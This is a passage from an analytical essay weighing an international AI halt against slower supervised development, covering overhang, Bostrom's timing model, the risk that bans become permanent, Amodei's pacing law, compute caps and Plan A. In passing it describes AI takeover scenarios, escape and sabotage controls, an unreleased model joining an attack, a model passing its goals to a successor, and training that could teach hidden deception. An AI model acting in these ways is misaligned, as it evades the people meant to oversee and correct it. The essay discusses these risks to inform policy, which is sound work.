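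MIRI answers the overhang objection by pointing out that its treaty would restrict research into chips and AI methods as well as large training runs. If the restrictions hold, this is a good answer, because even a twenty-year halt would then store up less than a year of ordinary progress. But people who want only a pause on training can't give this answer. Belrose noted that most proposals of the time, including the Future of Life Institute's open letter, didn't cover hardware, and she thought governments would find it much harder to restrict because chips have so many other uses. She also predicted that safety research would need official approval in case it made AI more capable, which would slow the research down. MIRI's treaty would make this problem worse than a pause on training would, because it restricts more research.

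### What has happened since 2023

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in the history of other technologies and found no clear examples. The closest case in the LessWrong discussion of its post was land speed records, where a partial catch-up didn't last. An AI Impacts reader gave a good reason to be careful with this result. Most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, but AI might be limited mostly by compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

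Cheaper chips seem to matter less than Belrose expected, given the recent growth figures. A doubling every 2.5 years is about a 1.3-fold improvement a year, a small part of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Most of that growth must have come from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. Companies buy many of those chips to meet demand for AI, so a pause that reduced demand would probably reduce the overhang too. Better methods are a larger worry, particularly if progress is closer to Epoch AI's newer guess of tenfold a year than to threefold.

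Belrose's argument also assumed that AI would advance gradually if governments left it alone. That was reasonable in 2023, but it is much less certain now that AI systems write most of Anthropic's code and OpenAI is openly trying to build an automated researcher. If AI starts to speed up its own development, continuing without a pause could produce the same sudden jump that she feared a pause would cause.

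### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make AI risk a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high chance of catastrophe could be worth accepting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and says that the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

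His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that with it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so about 1,400 years left on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more expected years of life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is acceptable. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

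The choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make the launch safer. A person's expected years are the years lived before the launch, plus 1,400 multiplied by the chance of surviving until the launch and the chance that it goes well. The best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

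The table gives some of his results. The figures in brackets apply if people value each future year 3 per cent less than the year before, which makes a distant gain in lifespan less attractive.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay (none) | No delay (none) | No delay (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | No delay (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
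| 50% | 7 months (8 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) | 4.6 years (4.6 years) |

Bostrom emphasises that the best delay is usually modest, because a long wait is unnecessary if safety research is fast and achieves little if that research is very slow. Decades of delay make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly.

Those are MIRI's beliefs. For someone who puts the risk at 99 per cent and expects research to cut it by 1 per cent a year, the best delay in the model is about 36 years, or 97 with the 3 per cent discount. So the paper is a weak argument against MIRI's case for a halt, but a much better one against the claim that a 10 per cent risk is enough to justify one. At 10 per cent, with research cutting the risk by a tenth each year, the formula gives no delay.

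A more detailed version separates the time needed to build a superintelligent system from any pause before its release. Bostrom assumes that safety research would go fastest once the system existed and researchers could test it. In his examples, the risk falls by 5 or 10 per cent a year before that, then at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for about four months and 25 per cent for the year after. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually comes just before release and lasts from a few months to a few years, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers could also speed up the earlier stage, it would often be better to do so.

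Averaged over those first sixteen months, the assumed progress is five to ten times as fast as before. If these assumed rates are right, the leaky pause described earlier would do harm, but the tight halt would not. Bostrom also assumes in his timing that a system does no harm until its developer releases it, which looks doubtful now that an unreleased OpenAI model has taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

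### A break-even sum for people now alive

A simpler calculation avoids most of the modelling. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of 8.2 billion. If a successful superintelligence would end all deaths at once, a year's delay would lead to 60 million deaths, or 0.73 per cent of everyone alive. To save as many lives as would be lost, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points.

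How demanding that standard is depends on the size of the risk. To meet it, a year of extra research must remove almost three-quarters of the risk if the risk is 1 per cent, about a fourteenth if it is 10 per cent, and less than a hundredth if it is 95 per cent.

A long halt is much harder to justify on this calculation. To save as many lives as it lost, a 20-year halt would have to cut the risk by about 15 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk was only 10 per cent to begin with. At that level of risk, a halt of more than about 14 years would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the danger completely. A 10 per cent risk therefore can't justify a halt of several decades for someone who counts only people now alive and expects superintelligence to end death.

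Bostrom's formula assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which implies about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. He is roughly right about average remaining lifespan, but most deaths come in old age, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than he assumes. If his formula used the true rate of 0.73 per cent, the best delay at a 10 per cent risk and 10 per cent yearly progress would rise from nothing to about five years. The real answer would be a little shorter, because the people now alive would be ageing. His case for launching immediately at moderate risk therefore comes partly from assuming the one-in-40 rate.

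The break-even figure also changes with what superintelligence would deliver and whose lives count.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed for each year of delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends all deaths at once | 0.73 percentage points |
| Permitted AI and ordinary medicine would prevent half of those deaths anyway | 0.37 |
| Superintelligence could prevent only a quarter of deaths | 0.18 |
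| 100 billion future people count equally with those alive today | 0.06 |
| All the people who might ever live count equally (Bostrom's 2003 estimate) | 0.0000001 |

The death toll from a halt would not be much smaller if the benefits of superintelligence spread slowly. New treatments need trials, factories and trained doctors, so cures might take ten years to spread. But a year's delay at the start would push the whole schedule back by a year, and about 60 million people would still die who would otherwise have lived, though those deaths would come later. The toll would be substantially lower only if superintelligence would leave many deaths unprevented, or if other medicine improves in the meantime.

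The second of these matters a lot for MIRI's treaty, which would keep medical AI legal. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. In one of his examples, if people become confident that age-related decline will fall by 90 per cent within five years, it may make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would expect to live to see it. Supporters of a halt therefore have a strong reason to fund research on ageing. However, medical AI often uses methods from general AI, so a strict ban on AI research could slow the medical progress that would make a halt less harmful.

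The break-even figure would be higher if the sum counted more than deaths, since many people would also gain relief from illness and poverty. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Aligned superintelligence might also prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. If it removed other extinction risks of 0.1 percentage points a year, the break-even figure would rise by the same amount.

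### Whose interests count

The largest differences in the table come from ethical assumptions. In his earlier work, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On that view, the lives lost during a halt hardly affect the decision.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving future people out of the new paper and for publishing such an easily misused result at a critical time. He also expects that most people would think it mad to accept even a 1 per cent chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 in exchange for a thousand-year life of their own. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

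Commenters on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made related objections. Jan Kulveit wrote that people now alive want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that carries on after them. Another commenter thought that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality. A third pointed out that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think concern for existing people alone is the correct ethical view, but that it may be part of the correct view and so is worth working out. He added that even this view would favour a much slower pace if people could somehow be made safe individually and collectively.

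Others defend the focus on people alive today. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026; not the Barnett who works at MIRI) supports faster development because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people. He observes that when people debate policies unrelated to AI, they almost never ask what the effects will be over billions of years.

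Governments do seem to give much more weight to present citizens than to distant generations, but they care at least somewhat whether those generations exist. A reader who gives future people even modest weight will get a break-even figure well below 0.7, and lost benefits are then a weak objection to a short pause. The objection still has some force against a halt of several decades, especially for someone who thinks the risk is small.

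### How a temporary ban becomes permanent

Counting future generations makes the harm from delay look small only if superintelligence eventually arrives. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, divided past moratoriums on technology into two groups. Scientists and governments soon lifted some, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Others became lasting law. A 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests led to the 1963 test ban treaty, and many countries' bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to human genes show no sign of ending.

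He described three ways AI could join the second group. Legislators could ban it outright, as they did with cloning. They could keep extending a temporary measure, as in Germany, where a three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a complete phase-out. Or regulators could make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. American companies may legally build nuclear plants, for example, but the country's nuclear capacity had hardly changed since 1990.

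Matthew Barnett put the chance of a lasting restriction on AI at between 10 and 50 per cent. He defined such a restriction as legal limits with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought that a temporary moratorium would tend to continue because nobody could prove that a new system was safe, and because people worried about their jobs would want to keep it. Overhang would make the moratorium even harder to end, since officials who foresaw a dangerous jump in capabilities would be reluctant to allow it.

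Bostrom suggests another way a halt could become permanent. The people who decide when to launch will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they have little personal reason to hurry. By the time their chosen date arrives, a new group with its own reasons for delay will have replaced them. Competition normally prevents this, but a single international body with wide discretion would have no competitors. He therefore thinks an international prohibition is more likely to become permanent than a pause by one leading company, which ends when a competitor catches up.

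### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Matthew Barnett's greatest worry was what governments would have to do to maintain a ban. He cited an estimate that about 10²⁴ FLOP, the same amount as the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI. In 2023 that much compute cost about $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even an international policy that made chips about ten times as expensive would lose its effect within a decade or so. Any country that left the agreement could also become enormously rich. He concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the distrust and corruption it created could outlast the ban. He would accept even this if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence came close to showing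 that.

One commenter on *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up a ban before they accepted global totalitarianism. That seems right for most democracies, and it exposes a tension in the argument, because loss of freedom and loss of progress each make the other less likely, though a world could suffer both. A ban that needs a police state to survive will probably collapse before it becomes permanent, while one that can survive for centuries without a police state threatens progress but not freedom.

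Bans on human cloning have lasted without a police state. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued cloning, even though they never explicitly coordinated and she thinks it could make them more competitive. The comparison with AI is imperfect because cloning's commercial rewards are small and slow to arrive. Grace also gives an example of the harm caution can do. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year.

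### What a chance of permanence is worth

For people now alive, a halt of sixty years is nearly as bad as a permanent one, since most of them would die before it ended. Whether the halt is permanent matters much more to someone who cares about future generations. Suppose a halt cuts the risk of extinction by *d* percentage points but has a chance *q* of never ending, and a world without superintelligence loses a share *s* of the value the future could have had. The halt is worthwhile only if *d* is greater than *q* × *s*. If it cuts the risk by 6 points and *s* is one half, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of it never ending is below 12 per cent.

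Matthew Barnett's range of 10 to 50 per cent covers restrictions that last only a little over ten years, so it is not an estimate of *q*. The figure for a permanent ban must be much lower, since a government would have to maintain the ban for as long as humanity lasted, and Barnett himself didn't consider that outcome particularly likely. The value of *s* is at least as uncertain. People might flourish for thousands of years without superintelligence, or they might die in some other catastrophe that it would have prevented.

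If the risk of extinction is 95 per cent, a halt is easily worth some chance that it becomes permanent, but if the risk is 2 or 3 per cent, even a small chance of permanence could cancel everything the halt gains. Better design can only partly solve this problem, because protecting against overhang conflicts with protecting against permanence. Strict control of chips and research would limit the jump in capabilities when a halt ended, but it would also make it easier for governments to continue the halt indefinitely.

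## Comparing a halt with slower, supervised development

Most people who fear advanced AI but oppose a halt want companies to keep developing it, but more slowly and under closer inspection. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) writes that safe development depends on the ability to make each new level of capability safe, to judge how much risk the next step carries, and to hold back when the risk is too high. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

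Supervised development has a large practical advantage over a halt because it can begin without a treaty. A company can delay a release and a legislature can order audits, and each step reduces the risk a little even if China refuses to negotiate. Researchers also get stronger models to study, and patients get any cures those models help find. The approach suits people who are unsure how hard alignment is, because regulators could loosen the rules if alignment work went well and tighten them, eventually to a full stop, if it went badly. Companies have been making promises about stopping since 2023, but much depends on whether anyone would actually do it.

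### Promises to stop if a model becomes dangerous

An if-then commitment is a promise to stop, or to add safeguards, if a model reaches a stated dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended such promises in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that if the decision were his, the world would pause AI at once. He put the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10 per cent, and thought that even decades might not be enough to prepare for it. But he could not impose a worldwide pause and was unsure whether a partial one would help, so he supported company policies built on if-then commitments as a compromise. Someone who thinks the danger is far off gives up little by promising to stop when it arrives. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which had published the first policy of this kind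 a month earlier.

That autumn, an anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory posted *Aim for Conditional Pauses*, which similarly advised campaigners to ask for pauses triggered by dangerous test results rather than an immediate pause.

Critics thought responsible scaling policies justified continued scaling. Siméon Campos argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies assumed by default that companies would build bigger models, and never specified numerically how much risk was acceptable.

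Since then, if-then commitments have worked better for adding safeguards than for stopping development. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish danger thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. A year later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security and filtering because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. This commitment worked roughly as Karnofsky had hoped. But in February 2026, before any threshold had forced it to stop training, Anthropic withdrew its promise to do so. The revised policy separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt, and commits the company to regular public reports on risk. Anthropic's remaining promise is to stop if safe development comes to look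 impossible, but Amodei has not named a test or an outside judge for deciding when that is the case.

Anthropic's withdrawal shows that a voluntary if-then commitment is weakest when keeping it would let a competitor take the lead, which is the situation it was written for. This doesn't make if-then commitments useless, but Karnofsky's compromise needs a government to make them binding on everyone.

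Some people think a careful company should stop even if others don't. In *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), Alexander (2026) disagrees. He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If governments can't arrange one, he wants the careful companies to stay ahead, then spend their whole lead on alignment research at the last moment, when nearly superintelligent systems can help. A company that has already dropped out can't do this. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a company could stop training more capable models, move its researchers to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed, losing at most a few months.

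Another of Irving's points counts against Anthropic's offer to pause if its leading rivals verifiably do. Although such a promise sounds easier to obtain than an actual pause, keeping it requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend, which companies seldom do.

### Amodei's two essays on pacing

In September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

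He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

He also explained why he wanted extra time now but had seen little use for it in 2023. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world, or deceive and cheat to any great extent, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. This is a good argument for having waited, but it also weakens the common objection that a halt would leave researchers idle. If present models can teach them that much, they would still have useful work to do with capabilities frozen at this level.

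The November essay outlines a law with five elements:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent recursive self-improvement without human intervention or understanding.
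5. The law would pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for these decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. The promises of 2023 failed because companies were free to revise their own thresholds, which such a law would prevent.

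The speed limit is the most original part. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make their chips run more efficiently, and nobody wants to ban that. Amodei suggests a waiting period instead. For the first 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company couldn't use it to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the period substantially. This would give people some time to examine each model before it helped build the next one.

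Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. Its delay of at least six weeks applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which it moved from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights before continuing. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

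A commenter on that post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a model and been about to spend the next weeks refining it anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't tell whether a delay is real, but evaluators inside the company might be able to, which is a good argument for having them.

### How much time each measure would buy

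Lifland estimated the effect of Amodei's measures using the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. He looked mainly at two milestones, an AI system as good as the best human AI researchers, which could fully automate their work, and a system that could do nearly all white-collar work. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which models a limit on how much of its compute a company may spend on making AI more capable.

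| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait, throughout the takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
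| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he stresses how uncertain they are. For the longer wait, he also makes the generous assumption that companies apply the wait to every small improvement in a model.

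In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks sets Anthropic back only two or three days because its research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the company will have better methods than it had in November, and these make up for most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to every new AI model. Its effect also grows as progress speeds up. While AI improves slowly, an AI research assistant from three months ago is nearly as good as the latest one, but once AI does most of the research, an assistant that old could be far behind.

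None of these figures measures safety. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay was worth far more than three days of slower progress. A company could also delay for a year without making its AI any safer. Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because Amodei is thinking about Anthropic's position among its competitors and Lifland about when dangerous AI arrives.

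Few people have tried to estimate how far a supervised slowdown would reduce the risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips between customers, safety research and capabilities research, while a regulator limits how much customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. In the model, moving chips from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if AI is less dangerous to begin with. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

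Gan's result is encouraging for supervised development because it suggests that companies could remove a third or more of the risk with little delay. But even in the more hopeful case, the remaining risk is 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent that MIRI calls unacceptable. The model also can't be used to compare this with a halt, because its regulator never allows a long delay.

In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reached similar numbers with a rougher method. In its example, full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover, and good regulation reduces this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that comes to roughly 1 per cent per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

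Under a limit on monthly risk, the total risk still grows with time. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk of disaster every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 42 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If regulation stretched the dangerous period to 30 months and the companies still ran the maximum monthly risk, the total would rise to about 60 per cent. Slowing down helps only if it cuts the monthly risk by a larger factor than it lengthens the period, so the regulator would need to limit the total risk as well.

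### Caps on compute or proof of safety

Amodei's preference for blocking unsafe models resembles a system of safety cases, in which a company must argue convincingly that a model is safe enough before using it. Westover (2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's objections to this system in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. The project argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would therefore rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, and Westover expects dangerous work to continue with "a stamp of approval". Campos said something similar in 2023.

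Westover also thinks safety cases would slow companies too late. He compares them to a plan to brake only near the edge of a cliff, which is unwise even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may not work well. A company could make dangerous discoveries without deploying a dangerous model, and a foreign state could steal them. A promise to stop later also does little to persuade China, whereas slowing down now would be visible and expensive.

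The AI Futures Project would rather limit the resources that go into AI research. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company would log all the work its chips do and identify which of it makes AI more capable, and an independent auditor would check the totals. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. It would keep earning money from its existing models.

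An auditor can check a percentage more easily than an argument about what a model might do. A cap also applies equally to every company, so officials can't easily use it to punish one they dislike. The hard part is classifying research, because many experiments serve both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities against the cap. That closes a loophole but also penalises some of the most useful safety research.

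Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that capping the compute used for AI R&D works about as well as requiring a waiting period before deployment, or slightly better. They would combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later.

Three months before Westover's post, the same group had said its best guess at the ideal regime was a limit on assessed risk, enforced by auditors. It had also acknowledged that a constant compute cap delays AI progress mostly while AI is still fairly weak, when an extra month is less useful to safety researchers. A cap is also a crude way to respond to evidence of danger. If a company caught its model trying to pass its own goals to its successor, a cap would still let the company use that model with its remaining compute.

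The two positions are compatible. A cap makes more sense now, while nobody can write a reliable safety case, and safety cases would make more sense later if the science improves. Leicht (2026) considers a pause a blunder and prefers pacing, but warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet settled what pacing means in practice, so politicians in a hurry may choose a bad version.

All of these measures would gain only limited time if the United States alone adopted them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China trails by 4 to 8 months now but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. Domestic pacing could therefore gain about a year. Larsen and Dean say that this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and want governments to use that year to arrange an international deal.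 MIRI also wants an international deal, but a different one.

### Plan A and MIRI's treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the deal it wants, which it calls Plan A, as a year-by-year story. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the steps:

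1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down 98.5 per cent of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can audit.
2. From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same time.
3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the best human minds. They keep it in data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades, and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch it.
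4. These systems work on alignment. When people are very sure of the results, perhaps around 2040, they hand some control to AI and later allow superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project calls MIRI's draft treaty Plan S. Both plans start by finding and monitoring the world's chips, but differ in almost everything after that.

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities | Stay near their present level | Rise to top human level by the mid-2030s |
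| AI research | Restricted, with a ban on publishing prohibited work | All public |
| Who works on alignment | People, with existing AI | Mostly AI systems, in guarded data centres |
| When superintelligence may come | When researchers know how to build it safely | About 2040, or later if the work needs longer |
| Starting point if the deal collapses | Roughly today's AI | AI as capable as the best humans |

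In *"Shut It Down" Is Simpler than "Controlled Takeoff"* (2025), Raymond Arnold argued that the two approaches share their hardest step, getting the chips under control. A controlled takeoff then requires officials to keep deciding which systems are safe enough, while companies and governments press them to approve. A shutdown requires far fewer of these decisions. Arnold seems right that a shutdown would be easier to administer, since a ban on large training runs is easier to apply than a limit that keeps changing. His argument is less convincing about politics, because Plan A offers more to the people who must agree to it. Alexander expects it to deliver a cure for cancer by 2035 and faster economic growth than most opponents of a slowdown promise.

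The plans treat secrecy in opposite ways. Plan A would publish AI research so that each side can see what the other is doing and outsiders can spot dangerous methods. One commenter on the scenario objected that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict what researchers may tell one another. Another replied that if only the US and Chinese governments knew such a method, each could use it in secret and neither could trust the other not to. One of the scenario's writers was open to harsher restrictions if there were enough political will, but feared that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

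If someone does find such a method, publishing it would be a disaster, and keeping it secret might only delay the disaster. Plan A depends on nobody finding such a method before about 2040, so it includes measures to slow progress in algorithms. MIRI's treaty depends on nobody finding one for even longer, though far fewer people would be looking.

The last row of the table is the strongest argument for MIRI's version. If the deal under Plan A collapsed in 2037, rival states would have systems as capable as the best human researchers and enormous numbers of chips to run them on. They could then reach superintelligence very quickly. To address this risk, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", meaning that the chips would be destroyed if the deal broke down. It is doubtful that governments would sacrifice chips that had become the basis of their economies. The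 collapse of a halt would be dangerous too, but the race would restart further from superintelligence.

Plan A also assumes unusually good government. Alexander says that in the story America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they naturally would. MIRI's treaty needs both powers to take the danger seriously, but after that it depends less on their judgement.

### How long to wait and how to finish

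Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. Agreements decay over time. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in trouble after barely two years. A longer timeline would also give secret projects more time to make progress with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would take more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. That share is optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5 per cent of the world's AI chips to stay unaccounted for even after more tracing. Better chips and algorithms would make cheating easier every year, and the world would stay exposed to dangers that aligned AI might remove, such as nuclear war.

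Suppose an agreement has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It would then have a 57 per cent chance of lasting from 2029 to 2040, but only a 21 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. For anyone who thinks 11 years is enough to solve alignment, this is a good reason to prefer Plan A. It's much less persuasive to someone who thinks the work needs 30 years, because Plan A would also fail if it finished on time with alignment unsolved.

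In the same discussion, one participant who had worked on the scenario reportedly preferred trying to gain more than 25 years. Another option was to restrict the chip supply heavily while letting algorithms improve, which might gain 15 to 30 years without a full halt. People also disagreed about how to use the time. One commenter wanted to make people more intelligent, so that wiser successors could decide what to do about superintelligence. A writer of the scenario thought this was very unlikely to reach most of the world's population even in 60 years. He hoped for smaller gains, such as better public understanding and tools for verifying what people and governments do. He also conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

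Neither plan has a precise test for when it should end. Plan A requires people to become very certain that human-level systems are aligned, and then sets a higher standard for superintelligence. Alexander says that if the trusted systems ask to wait until 2100, people should agree. MIRI's halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. The vetoes in the draft treaty would allow either the American or the Chinese government to prolong the halt by itself. That protects the world from one government's impatience but gives a great deal of power to whichever government is more cautious or more self-interested.

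Plan A handles the ending somewhat better. Officials would raise the ceiling many times before the final decision, and each increase would produce evidence about whether their methods work. Under a halt, they would have to raise it for the first time after decades without practice, relying on theory and experiments on old models.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks critics worry far too much about how a halt would end. She argues that people won't forget about advanced AI if it is as valuable as the critics believe, and she sees no reason to trust today's society with the decision more than a later one. She compares the critics to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She is probably right that people would still want AI, but under MIRI's treaty, ending the halt would also require the two governments with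 a veto to act on that desire.

A halt would deprive safety researchers of stronger models, but it could give them much more compute and more colleagues. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company spends 4 per cent of its compute on research that doesn't advance capabilities. If a halt freed the 64 per cent it spends on capabilities and all of it went to safety, safety research would have 17 times as much compute. MIRI's limits on large training runs and on publishing would waste some of this, and companies might prefer to sell the compute to customers. The researchers would still have more chips, more colleagues free to work on safety and, if Amodei is right about the gold mine, plenty to study. But they couldn't check whether their methods still work on systems much more capable than today's.

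### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Plan A, Alexander's last-minute plan and OpenAI's hopes for an automated researcher all rely on AI to do most of the alignment work. The attraction is the amount of research AI could do. Alexander imagines billions of human-level systems putting in tens of billions of researcher-years, whereas a halt would leave the work to a few thousand people and existing models.

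Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI object in their book that an AI system capable enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous to use, so people would need to have solved the problem before they could safely ask for help. They also argue that people couldn't tell a correct solution from a convincing wrong one until it was too late.

Plan A partly addresses the worry about dangerous assistants. It requires only that people can stop the systems from escaping and catch them if they sabotage their work, so the systems don't have to be trustworthy. Alexander expects these controls to work on human-level systems but accepts that they wouldn't contain a superintelligence. He also expects that, without a race, companies could keep building models that reason in readable text. That is possible, but AISI's December findings show a trend away from readable reasoning, and a deal that began in 2029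 would have to reverse several more years of that trend.

Two studies from August 2026 test parts of the argument. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as alignment researchers. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

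This is good evidence against a sweeping version of MIRI's first objection. The agents weren't superintelligent or fully aligned, yet they did useful alignment work better than experts did. But each failure had a score, so the agents could try many ideas and keep those that improved it. Nobody has a score for whether a superintelligence would spare humanity. The models they repaired were also small and weren't trying to deceive the people who measured them. A method that reduces measured deception in such a model might train a stronger one to deceive in ways the measurement doesn't detect.

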